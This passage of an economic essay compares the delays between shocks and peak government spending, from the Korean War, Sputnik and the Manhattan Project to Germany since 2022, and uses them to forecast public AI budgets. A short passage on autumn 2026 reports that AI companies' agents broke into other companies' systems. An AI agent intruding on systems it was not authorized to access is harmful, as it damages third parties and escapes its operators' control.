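The estimates for Korea agree closely with the budget record. China's entry accounts for 41 percent of the two quarters' combined news, and about 40 percent of the increase in the Defense Department's budget came from requests officials prepared after the Chinese attack. The 75 percent figure for Pearl Harbor is harder to interpret. Ramey notes that spending estimates were already soaring before December 7, because German submarines were sinking American ships and *Business Week* expected the country to enter the war.

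The later shocks are clearest in the buildup after the 2001 attacks. Upward revisions from the attacks through the end of 2007 total about $1.8 trillion. Only 5 percent of that came in the quarter of the attacks, and 41 percent in the last quarter of 2007. This matches the budget record, which shows that the government had decided on little of the buildup in 2001.

Ramey then used a statistical model to trace how spending usually changes after such news. Total government spending peaked six quarters later and returned to normal after about four years. The six quarters include the time firms need to fill orders. *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?* (Briganti and Sellemi, 2023) found that defense contracts are counted as government spending only when the government pays on delivery, two or three quarters after the award.

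Ramey's estimate of six quarters is shorter than almost every outlay delay in the comparison table, mainly because it measures the response to one piece of news, while a war can bring fresh news for years. Adding six quarters to the date China entered the Korean War gives a peak in the spring of 1952, about half a year before the midpoint of the actual peak year. Adding six quarters to the large revision of late 2007 gives a peak in the spring of 2009, about a year too early. For NASA, the same calculation gives a peak three years too early, probably because NASA had to develop the rockets before it could buy them in quantity.

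The estimate also depends heavily on the two largest wars. Ramey's news variable explains 42 percent of the variation in defense spending growth from 1939 to 2008, but only 8 percent from 1955 onward. Two other buildups on her list took much longer than six quarters. In the Congressional Research Service's constant-dollar figures, budget authority peaked 2.9 years after the February 1965 attack in Vietnam and 5.3 years after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

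The buildup after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was slow but predictable. In January 1981, OMB forecast defense spending for the next several years very accurately. Its February 2003 forecast was too low, mainly because OMB assumed that the United States would not invade Iraq. A long climb can therefore follow a schedule the government chose early or result from later decisions, and the time to peak alone doesn't show which.

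### Military buildups in 164 countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) studies military spending in a much larger sample of 164 countries since 1946. It counts a "boom" when the two-year average of defense spending rises by at least 1 percentage point of GDP, and the boom lasts until spending falls as a share of GDP. There were 215 booms by this definition, about half of them linked to a war on the country's own territory.

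The average boom lasted a little over two and a half years and raised spending by 2.7 percentage points of GDP. Most of the increase came in the first year, and nearly all of it within three. In advanced economies at war, booms averaged three and a half years and 4.5 points, but judging by the study's annex, that group appears to include only six booms.

These figures suggest that the Korean surge was fairly typical and the one after 2001 unusually long. But the measured length of a boom depends a good deal on the rule for ending it. *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026) repeats the count in that annex with a definition adapted from the economists Marzian and Trebesch, which starts a boom after two years of unusually fast growth and ends it only after two consecutive years of decline. Under this definition, the average length rises to almost six years. Halving the original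 threshold to 0.5 points of GDP nearly doubles the number of booms but hardly changes their length.

The study also tried to separate booms with foreign causes from those driven by oil revenue, recessions or domestic unrest. The staff had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify the 116 peacetime booms by motive, then checked each answer by hand. The 59 with foreign causes lasted 2.4 years on average in advanced economies and 2.8 years elsewhere, so a foreign threat does not seem to have made booms noticeably shorter or longer.

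The IMF's averages are not directly comparable with a time to peak, because they count from when spending rises and leave out any wait between the shock and the first increase. For NASA, that would omit the 327 days between Sputnik and the agency's first appropriation. The sample also has the same selection problem as the four American cases, because it includes only countries whose spending rose. It is much better evidence on how long buildups last than on how soon governments start them.

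Borrowing lets a government spend before it has settled who will pay. The IMF found that deficits grew by an average of 1.1 percentage points of GDP in a boom's first year, while revenue rose by only 0.2 points. Cuts to other programs mattered mainly in later years. A country with strict limits on borrowing may therefore find it harder to move quickly.

### Covid vaccines in 2020

The American vaccine program of 2020 was quicker than any of the four main cases. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31. The first money came 35 days later, on March 6, when an emergency law provided $8.3 billion, including more than $3 billion for research on vaccines, treatments and tests.

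In May the administration launched Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defense departments, with a budget of about $10 billion, which grew to roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. In late December Congress added nearly $20 billion for making and buying vaccines and treatments. By this rough count, budget authority peaked in FY2021, whose midpoint is 1.2 years after the emergency declaration. Regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11, 2020.

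The government gained much of its speed by paying for factories and ordering doses while trials were still running, accepting that some of the money would go to vaccines that failed. It did not always have to pay early. In July 2020 it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable after authorization and delivery, so the company could plan production around a guaranteed buyer months before the government paid for a dose.

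The program had a clear goal and no shooting war, like the Moon landing. At $18 billion, less than 0.1 percent of GDP, it was also tiny compared with a military buildup. Congress was approving trillions in other pandemic relief, so the program faced little competition for money. Like NASA, it is better evidence about expanding one technology than about raising total spending.

### Germany since 2022

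Germany's response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, can look very fast or very slow, depending on which step is measured. Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces. The fund needed a constitutional amendment because Germany's "debt brake" limits government borrowing. Parliament approved it in June, and the law took effect on July 1, 127 days after the invasion.

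The annual budgets rose much more gradually. These are planned amounts in billions of euros, at current prices.

| Year | Regular defense budget | Special fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.9 | – | 46.9 |
| 2022 | 50.4 | – | 50.4 |
| 2023 | 50.1 | 8.4 | 58.5 |
| 2024 | 52.0 | 19.8 | 71.8 |
| 2025 | 62.4 | 24.1 | 86.5 |
| 2026 | 82.7 | 25.5 | 108.2 |

If the whole €100 billion fund counts as authority in 2022, when parliament created it, that year's total is about €150 billion, more than in any later year in the table. Planned spending, however, was still rising in 2026, more than four years after the invasion. Parliament approves the fund's spending plan each year, so the fund was not quite the same as an American appropriation. Still, the two measures differ more on the timing of the peak than they do in any of the American cases.

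Agreeing on a sum did not make Germany's defense surge quick. Scholz named the sum within three days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the armed forces then had to choose equipment, negotiate contracts and wait for delivery. The regular defense budget barely grew until 2025, while the debt brake, which limits government borrowing, still applied to it. In March 2025 parliament exempted most defense spending from the limit, and the 2026 plan raised the regular budget by about a third from the year before. That timing suggests that borrowing rules had held spending back, though growing doubts about American support for Europe in the same months may also have contributed to the increase.

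Germany's allies have also chosen a long schedule. In June 2025 NATO's members gave themselves ten years, until 2035, to raise spending on defense and related security to 5 percent of GDP. The IMF's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026) describes the required rise as broadly similar in size to the average defense spending boom since the Second World War. Past governments usually completed a rise of that size in about three years.

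## Evidence of returns as a trigger, from the atomic bomb to AI

Germany raised its defense budget after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the four American surges also followed past events. For AI, the question is whether evidence that a technology will pay off in economic growth or military strength can also trigger a surge in spending.

Evidence of returns probably triggers spending more slowly than an attack does. It builds up over years, and experts can disagree about it until someone has built the technology, whereas everyone knows at once that an attack has happened. Some events are both kinds of trigger. Sputnik alarmed Americans because it showed that Soviet rockets worked, so it was evidence about a technology as well as a threat.

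The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States committed to building one based on expert estimates, before anyone had made enough uranium or plutonium for a single weapon. Spending peaked almost five years after President Roosevelt first heard that a bomb might be possible, and about three years after his science advisers received the estimate that convinced them.

### Two years of small sums

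In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. On October 11, 1939, a month after war broke out in Europe, Roosevelt received a set of papers that included a letter signed by Albert Einstein. According to a history published by the National Academies, the papers described a possible chain reaction in uranium and a strong likelihood that German scientists would try to turn it into a weapon.

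Roosevelt acted quickly but cautiously (Department of Energy, 2010). He set up a Uranium Committee, which met within ten days and soon recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first federal money, $6,000, followed in February 1940. The delay of about four months is similar to the 94 days after the invasion of South Korea, but the small sum shows that the speed of a first payment is a poor measure of commitment.

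The caution was reasonable given what scientists knew. Enrico Fermi, who led the chain reaction experiments at Columbia University, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." He expected to build a reactor, but a reactor would be far too big to drop from an aircraft. A bomb needed uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. A single 1940 machine would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. Private foundations, rather than the government, paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

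The fall of France changed how the government organized uranium research more than how much it spent on it. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee. The new committee took over uranium research and had its own access to funding, so the scientists no longer depended on the military for money. But uranium had to compete with the committee's other early priorities, including radar and submarine detection.

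### The report that changed minds

By the spring of 1941 some physicists were complaining that the work was too slow. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, and a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported on May 17. The committee thought that more funding could produce radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and a reactor for ships in three or four years. A bomb might come at some unknown date, but not before 1945. Bush wanted evidence that uranium would matter in a war the country might soon enter, and the report did not provide it. A second, engineering review in July also found no prospect of immediate applications.

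Days later Bush received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee, which had been studying the same question since 1940. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls it the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. The committee estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. The Nuclear Museum describes the report as the proof that Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, had been waiting for.

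The British supplied a specific forecast rather than proof, since nobody had yet produced a chain reaction. It gave a weight, a means of delivery and a date that fell within the war. The date was wrong. The Army tested the first bomb in July 1945, four years after the draft reached Bush, so Compton's disappointing first report had been closer to the truth. The US government committed the money on the more optimistic forecast, and might have committed much less if that forecast had been accurate.

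Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush was to move as fast as possible on research, find out what a bomb would cost and discuss construction with the Army, but he could not start production without further permission. In November a third report from Compton's committee supported the British view. It put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush forwarded the report on November 27, ten days before Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt gave his approval on January 19, 1942.

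It is hard to say how much of that approval was due to the evidence and how much to the attack. The evidence probably explains the research decision, which Roosevelt made two months before Pearl Harbor, but he approved the larger effort only once the country was at war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programs, describes America's entry into the war as galvanizing the project. On December 20 Compton proposed a timetable for achieving a chain reaction by October 1942 and producing usable amounts of plutonium by the end of 1944. He might well have proposed something similar in peacetime, but he would have had a weaker case for the money.

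Fear of Germany was also part of the argument throughout. Conant had wanted to put uranium research aside until after the war, but when other scientists described a definite weapon to him in September 1941, he replied that "we must do it first" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014). The evidence changed his mind about whether a bomb was possible, and the possibility of a German bomb made the matter urgent. The atomic bomb therefore shows how a government responded to evidence of returns when it already had an enemy that might obtain them, rather than how a government responds to a promising technology alone.

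### Counting to the peak in 1944

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts peak spending on the bomb in 1944, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts it in 1946.

The second date is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with other figures in the same document. The Congressional Research Service puts peak-year funding at 1 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP. Both can be true only if federal outlays were about

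0.4 ÷ 1.0 = 40 percent of GDP

That fits FY1944 and FY1945. By FY1946 the war was over and federal outlays had fallen to about a quarter of GDP. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* graphs monthly figures from the Army's history of the project, which also peak around 1944. Spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive.

Each delay in the table runs from a possible trigger to July 1, 1944, the middle of the calendar year. If the peak was in FY1945 instead, each delay is half a year longer.

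| Starting event | Date | Years to peak |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt receives the warning | October 11, 1939 | 4.7 |
| Bush receives the British draft | July 1941 | 3.0 |
| Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | December 7, 1941 | 2.6 |
| Roosevelt approves Bush's report | January 19, 1942 | 2.4 |
| Roosevelt approves $500 million | December 28, 1942 | 1.5 |

The delay counted from the British draft is almost the same as the 3.1 years that total defense outlays took to peak after Pearl Harbor. This is partly because the bomb project drew on the same wartime economy. But the similarity still suggests that persuasive evidence can move a government about as fast as an attack can, at least when the government is also at war.

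Choosing the British draft as the starting point involves some hindsight, because historians know that it worked. Bush received three expert assessments within about two months in 1941 and found two of them disappointing. Someone predicting the surge at the time would not have known which assessment to count from, or whether a fourth would be needed.

The final decision also has no clear date. Atomic Archive argues that no single decision created the project, that the essential pieces were in place by January 1942 and that the $500 million followed from them. This seems right about the direction of policy but less so about the money, because the government was still working out the cost in 1942. Bush wrote to Roosevelt on March 9 that Vice President Henry Wallace had brought the budget director into the small group handling policy to discuss funds. The Army took over construction that summer,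 and General Leslie Groves took charge in September.

Estimates of the bomb's cost rose as the work advanced. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein 2011) found that by the end of 1942 Bush was telling Roosevelt the bomb would cost $400 million. The total through 1946 came to $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the first estimate. Part of the delay between approval and peak spending was therefore the time it took to learn how big the job was. Roosevelt might have hesitated longer if he had known the true cost in January 1942.

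Most of the $1.89 billion spent on the Manhattan Project through 1945 went into factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes 73 percent of the total to plant and the rest to operations. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounts for 4 percent. When most of a budget goes into building facilities, spending rises steeply during construction and then falls, as it did for NASA. AI is fairly similar in this respect, since data centers and chips also have to be paid for before they produce anything.

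The government was still unsure of success when spending was near its peak. In mid-1944 the magnetic separation plant was breaking down, the largest plant lacked a working filter and the plutonium reactors were short of usable fuel. Roosevelt's administration had by then spent at least most of a billion dollars on the strength of a forecast. This suggests that governments may not wait for proof before they pay for AI, though a president in a world war could take a much larger gamble than one in peacetime.

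### Why Congress caused little delay

The project probably saved months because few people had to be convinced. In March 1942 the policy group had five members: Bush, Conant, Roosevelt's vice president, his secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. At the end of that year Bush advised Roosevelt to ask Congress for $315 million to spend at his own discretion, because defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy." According to Wellerstein, Bush also doubted that any committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction.

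The Army paid for the atomic bomb mostly with money that Congress had voted under other headings. The War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) lists two sources, the Corps of Engineers and an account called "Expediting Production." The time to first funding cannot be measured for the bomb because the large wartime accounts were already law, and officials only had to redirect part of them.

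Sources disagree about how much Congress knew. The Congressional Research Service, relying partly on Groves's memoir, describes a "blank check" in February 1944 from congressional leaders who knew nothing about the project. But the War Department memorandum, written a year later by the office responsible for the money, refers to talks with the Speaker of the House and other leaders, and to secret sessions in which officials mentioned the project in general terms. The memorandum was written closer to the events and seems more reliable. A few leaders probably knew that a large secret weapon existed and agreed not to ask for details.

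A government could not easily fund AI the way the United States funded the bomb. The bomb took 1 percent of federal outlays at its peak, when Congress was voting huge sums for the war with little scrutiny. An AI program that took a similar share would need an open vote in both houses, unless it were small enough to fit inside the classified defense budget. However, lawmakers in 1942 could not have examined the evidence for the bomb. Anyone can try an AI system, so public evidence may convince a legislature sooner than a secret report would have.

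### Energy research after the oil embargo

The expected return from the atomic bomb was military. The oil shocks of the 1970s are a better test of how governments respond to the prospect of an economic return, because a high oil price is direct evidence that a substitute for oil would be profitable.

The Congressional Research Service compares the bomb and Moon programs with the energy research that followed the Arab oil embargo of October 1973. Federal funding for energy technology, in current dollars, peaked in FY1980, whose midpoint is 6.5 years after the embargo. A second oil shock, after the Iranian Revolution of 1979, came only about a year before that peak, so the long delay may again combine two responses. In constant dollars, funding was high throughout 1975 to 1980, which suggests that much of the rise came earlier than the peak year implies.

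The energy surge was also smaller, reaching 0.1 percent of GDP in its peak year, compared with 0.4 percent for each of the other two programs. President Jimmy Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war," but Congress did not fund it on that scale. Funding fell when oil prices fell in the 1980s. Oil prices rose again between 2004 and 2008, but research funding had not increased comparably by 2009.

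The Congressional Research Service offers two explanations besides the lack of a military threat. First, the bomb and Moon programs each had a single goal, while energy research was meant to produce cheap, clean and secure supplies all at once. Second, the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, while private firms and households would have to buy any new energy technology, so officials argued over whether the state should choose technologies at all.

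Both points apply to AI. Private firms build the leading systems and sell most of their output to other firms and the public, so a government could conclude that the returns are real and still leave the investment to those firms. Energy research, the one case of an economic return, therefore suggests a slower and smaller response than the bomb does. But many energy technologies never became competitive, so the evidence that they would be profitable weakened over time, which may not happen with AI.

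### The Commission's proposal and DeepSeek

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. The Commission listed this recommendation first in its annual report. It did not say how much to spend, but it asked Congress to authorize multiyear contracts.

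The recommendation could not commit money by itself, and Congress did not create such a program in the following year. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to use AI in scientific research, with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in ambition and urgency. Its goal was scientific discovery rather than general intelligence, and it depended on Congress for funding.

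Two months after the Commission's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems, apparently at much lower cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment." The comparison fits in one respect, because R1, like Sputnik, was both a rival's success and evidence of what the technology could do.

The first American budget law after R1's release was a continuing resolution that Congress passed in March 2025 for the rest of the fiscal year, and it was not a response to R1. The first new money for AI came in the tax and spending law that Trump signed on July 4, 165 days after the release. That law gave the Department of Energy $150 million for AI models for science and provided larger sums for military AI and drones. Lawmakers had reasons unrelated to DeepSeek to fund all of these, so 165 days is at best a lower limit on how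 long it took for R1 to prompt new funding.

In its FY2026 budget request, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Most of it was for uncrewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, so the figure should not be read as an AI budget. Congress may also appropriate a different amount.

Announcements elsewhere are even harder to convert into budget authority:

- China registered a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) on January 17, 2025. This was three days before DeepSeek released R1, so the fund cannot have been a response. It also buys stakes in companies over several years, which makes it a poor match for an annual appropriation.
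- The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would "mobilize" €200 billion for AI. Most of that was to come from private investors. The Commission planned to draw its own initial contribution from existing EU programs, and its regular AI research funding was about €1 billion a year.

These figures measure different things. The American energy money was enacted, the Pentagon's figure was requested, the Chinese fund was capital to invest and the European total was a target. Adding or ranking them would therefore be a poor guide to which government was spending most. They suggest that DeepSeek's R1 did not set off a surge in spending in its first half year. R1 resembles Sputnik in this respect, since NASA's first appropriation also came most of a year after the launch and was small.

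### The American measures of autumn 2026

In 2026 AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks, which is evidence that AI has military value. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that year that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. This is evidence of danger from a country's own technology rather than from a rival.

Evidence that a weapon is useful gives governments a reason to spend, while an accident mainly gives them a reason to impose controls. The accord that Trump and technology executives signed in late September dealt with control. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the companies agreed to adopt voluntary standards, work with independent auditors and keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Trump had dismissed warnings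 about AI as a "hoax" and favored building data centers quickly.

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's reasoning was close to Conant's in 1941. "The risk of not being first is high," he told an interviewer, as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). But the task force was assigned to study risks and opportunities for 120 days, recommend a role for the federal government, and look for better ways to handle AI incidents under existing authorities.

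None of this provides new budget authority, since neither a voluntary accord nor a task force can commit public money. The assignment also implies that the administration had not yet settled on a large federal program, almost two years after the Commission proposed one.

If the 120 days run from the announcement, the recommendations are due on February 1, 2027, the same day the president's FY2028 budget is due in Congress. Under the normal process, the administration will already have made the main decisions in that budget, and the money would not be available until October 2027. A supplemental appropriation could be faster, as it was in 1950 and 2001, but both of those followed an attack.

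The nearest parallel in the history of the bomb is the Uranium Committee of October 1939. Roosevelt also asked that group to review the technology and recommend a suitable role for the government, and its work first led to $6,000 in funding. The parallel is imperfect because even Fermi doubted in 1939 that a bomb would work, while AI systems in 2026 already had paying customers and visible military uses. A recommendation to spend heavily on AI would therefore meet less scientific doubt than Bush faced, though critics might still object that private firms were already funding it.

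## The argument from past delays to future AI budgets

The delays in the American record can support a forecast for AI budgets. The argument has four premises:

1. Some event will convince legislatures that AI's returns are decisive for the economy or for military power.
2. After events like that, governments have reached peak funding within about 1.5 to 8 years.
3. AI would resemble the quick cases.
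4. State money would add to private money.

So public AI budgets would reach most of their peak within about two years of the event.

The conclusion about timing depends only on the first three premises, because a public budget could peak in two years even if it only replaced private money. But how much state money would speed up AI depends on whether it adds to private spending, and legislators who doubt that it does would have less reason to vote for it.

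### Would any event convince a legislature?

Tom Davidson, who modelled AI progress for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes the fullest case that governments will be convinced. In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), he expected the governments of powerful nations, their militaries and the heads of large technology companies to "wake up" to AI's value before anyone built artificial general intelligence. He thought AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while investment in it was then in the tens of billions. He argued that once these actors noticed such a large gap, they would raise spending about as fast as they could. In his view, they would notice by the time AI was producing trillions, and probably much earlier, because of impressive demonstrations.

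In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts the wake-up at the point where AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the switch and could make it within a year. He values 20 percent of tasks at about $10 trillion a year, so 6 percent would be worth roughly $3 trillion. The threshold is based on what AI could do if firms adopted it wherever it was profitable, so the wake-up could come well before anyone earns that money.

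However, the evidence may stay disputed for years. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (March 2026) reported that market analysts could not yet connect AI investment to appreciable returns, even though demand for AI capacity exceeded supply. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) tried to infer the returns from what the largest technology firms were investing. They calculated that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7 times to justify the investment projected through 2027. But their scenarios for extra economic growth by 2030 range from 5 to 58 percentage points, and they cite another economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Legislators can therefore find economic estimates to support very different budgets.

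Governments sometimes act before they have proof, as Roosevelt did when he funded the atomic bomb on a forecast. Military returns may also be easier to demonstrate than economic ones, since legislators can watch an AI system break into a network but cannot directly observe its effect on GDP. Legislatures therefore seem likely to be convinced eventually, though it is less likely that a single event will convince them. If opinion shifts gradually over several years, there is no clear date from which to measure the delay, and the historical delays become hard to apply.

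### Where the count begins

The range of 1.5 to 8 years mixes two measures. The low end is for budget authority, the spending Congress approves, in the Korean War, and the high end is for outlays, the money actually paid out, at NASA after Sputnik. For budget authority alone, counted from the main triggers and in constant dollars where available, the longest delay is NASA's 7.2 years. In the IMF's much larger sample of military buildups, most of the increase usually came in the first year, which gives some reason to expect a delay near the short end of the range.

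This set of delays excludes shocks that led to no surge in spending, such as the Gulf crisis of 1990. A defender of the argument can answer that the first premise already assumes that the legislature is convinced, and in 1990 Congress never concluded that the country needed a larger military.

That answer is fair, but it means counting from when the government is convinced rather than from the shock. Counted that way, budget authority took 3.7 years to peak for NASA, starting from Gagarin's flight, and 5.0 years for the Iraq buildup, starting from the invasion. The range narrows to roughly 1.5 to 5 years, but only because it leaves out the time it took to convince the government. For NASA, that was three and a half years, about half of the total delay.

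Estimating when AI budgets will peak requires adding the two periods. The historical record provides some evidence about the length of the second period but very little about the first.

### Which past surges AI resembles

AI has one large advantage over the Moon program because the things a government would buy already exist. A government could sign contracts for chips and data centers in its first month, and builders have shown that they can move quickly. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) notes that the AI company xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 months is usually considered very impressive for a similar project.

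The quickest surges, however, were for wars. A peacetime AI program would be closer to energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. That research had no single goal, depended on private buyers and took 6.5 years to reach peak funding. The federal government also has not decided which agency would run an AI program.

Even investors, who can spend without a vote, have not moved especially fast. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest spenders on AI infrastructure had capital expenditure of $155 billion in 2022 and forecast $755 billion for 2026. The halfway point is $455 billion, which the firms first pass in 2026. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the trigger, they took 3.6 years by the midpoint rule, as long as defense authority took after September 2001. Investment has probably not peaked yet.

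The best reply is NASA, whose appropriations got halfway to their peak 1.7 years after Gagarin's flight, without a war. The program was also about as large as what people now propose for AI. But NASA already existed and had a plan. Without a war or an agency ready to spend the money, AI looks more like a middling case than a quick one, with budget authority peaking perhaps three to five years after the government is convinced. The comparison with the quick cases is therefore the weakest of the four premises.

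### Investors moved before governments

In all four main American cases, the new money came mainly from the government. With AI, private firms were spending on the scale of a national program before any government was. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centers and chips) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital expenditure, billions | Relative to US GDP |
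|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The percentages somewhat overstate American AI investment, because they are the firms' worldwide spending, including warehouses and offices, divided by US GDP alone. But forecasts have kept rising. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an estimate of $646 billion for the year, or about 2 percent of GDP. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that by late October the four largest firms, excluding Oracle, planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion.

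The Council on Competitiveness' *Council Insights* (2026) compared the February estimates of a little over $600 billion to about two thirds of annual US defense spending. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, Slok (2026) calculates that private AI investment is rising by about 0.85 points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 points in the fastest years of the housing boom. That is much faster than NASA's outlays rose after Gagarin's flight (about 0.12 points a year), but much slower than defense outlays rose in the Korean War (about 3 points a year).

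Public money could still add something, because firms may invest too little in AI research when other firms benefit from their discoveries. The research institute Epoch AI allows for this possibility in *GATE* (2025), its model of how investment in AI affects economic growth. Such underinvestment is the standard economic case for public research funding. The case applies less well to data centers, whose owners can charge for their use.

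A second reason is that private funding could fall sharply. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Investors then cut almost $900 billion from the market value of the four largest firms, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. Slok warns that investment could fall about as fast as it has grown if demand disappoints. A government that considered AI vital might then step in. But investors would probably be leaving because returns had disappointed, which is when a legislature would be hardest to convince.

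The main doubt about public money is whether it could buy anything extra. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, so money was not the constraint. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that the head of Samsung expects the shortage of AI memory chips to worsen in 2027, and that the company's profit margin has reached a record 72 percent. If factories are already full, another buyer mostly raises prices. The effect reaches other industries too. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American home building shrank in the third quarter of 2026 as data centers squeezed it out.

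This objection is serious for the first year or two and weaker after that, because high prices pay for new factories. Unlike firms, a government can also order suppliers to serve it first, speed up permits for power plants or take over existing computing capacity. None of these needs a large appropriation, so a government could do a great deal for AI while its AI budget stayed small.

### Two models of a spending surge

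Davidson's model includes guesses about how fast spending would grow after the wake-up. He bases them partly on historical cases like the budgets discussed here.

| Type of spending | Growth before | Growth after | Time to double after | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, worldwide | – | 22% | 3.2 years | Growth of a leading chipmaker, wartime munitions output, time to build a chip factory |
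| Hardware research | 4–5% | 17% | 4.1 years | US research spending after the Second World War, recent growth at chip companies |
| Software research | 20% | 25% | 2.8 years | Recent growth in the number of AI researchers |

These are continuous rates, so 22 percent means the total grows by a factor of e^0.22, or 1.25, in a year. Davidson reached that figure by averaging three rough ranges, one for each piece of evidence. American munitions output grew by as much as 80 percent a year in the Second World War, but he put the munitions range at 20 to 30 percent because factories could switch to shells far more easily than to advanced chips. He called all of these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data."

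The figures describe what the world could produce. Davidson thought that after the wake-up, buyers would be willing to pay for more chips than anyone could make, so he did not model how they would raise the money. His model leaves out legislatures, budget cycles and the delay between a vote and a payment. That was reasonable for estimating chip output, but it means the model assumes, rather than estimates, how quickly public budgets could grow.

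Capital expenditure at the five firms grew 69 percent in 2025, and their forecasts imply that it will nearly double in 2026, far above any rate in the table. The comparison is loose because Davidson counted chips and excluded price increases, but it suggests that many technology executives have already had their wake-up.

Davidson thought his model might be too cautious because it makes hardware research grow faster after the wake-up but leaves out a one-time jump. The history of budget surges also supports this concern. Public funding has often jumped, and a steady growth rate of 17 or 22 percent could not produce a rise like the one in the first year of the Korean buildup.

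In a July 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho instead imagine a US government project that pools private firms' computing power and costs as much relative to GDP as the great programs of the past. The Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4 percent would come to about $122 billion a year, and Apollo's 0.8 percent to about $244 billion. They estimate that with three years of spending at the Apollo level, the project could by the end of 2027 train a model with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

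Berg and Ho also checked whether there would be enough electricity. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants have typically taken about five years to build, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim much of it. They therefore expected chips to run short before power did.

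Berg and Ho assume "ample investment and political support" in their estimate, so it does not show that Congress would vote for such a project. They say that they are not predicting a national project. They also mention that a war over Taiwan might prompt one, and that the same war could cut off the supply of chips.

Much of the gain in their estimate also comes from pooling rather than new money. They found that American buyers were already on course to spend close to $244 billion a year on AI hardware, and that pooling alone would bring progress forward by about a year. Private spending has since grown, and the four largest firms plan to spend about three times the Apollo amount in 2026. A government that matched Apollo's share of GDP would now be a large customer in a market it did not control.

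### Shocks that lead to restraint

A shock could also lead governments to restrain AI, in which case public funding might not surge at all. The American measures of autumn 2026, for example, dealt mainly with control.

Restrictions can also come sooner than funding. A president can issue an order under existing law within days, while the first appropriation took 7 to 327 days in the four main cases. If a frightening event happens, the first visible response may well be a restriction, even if a large budget follows.

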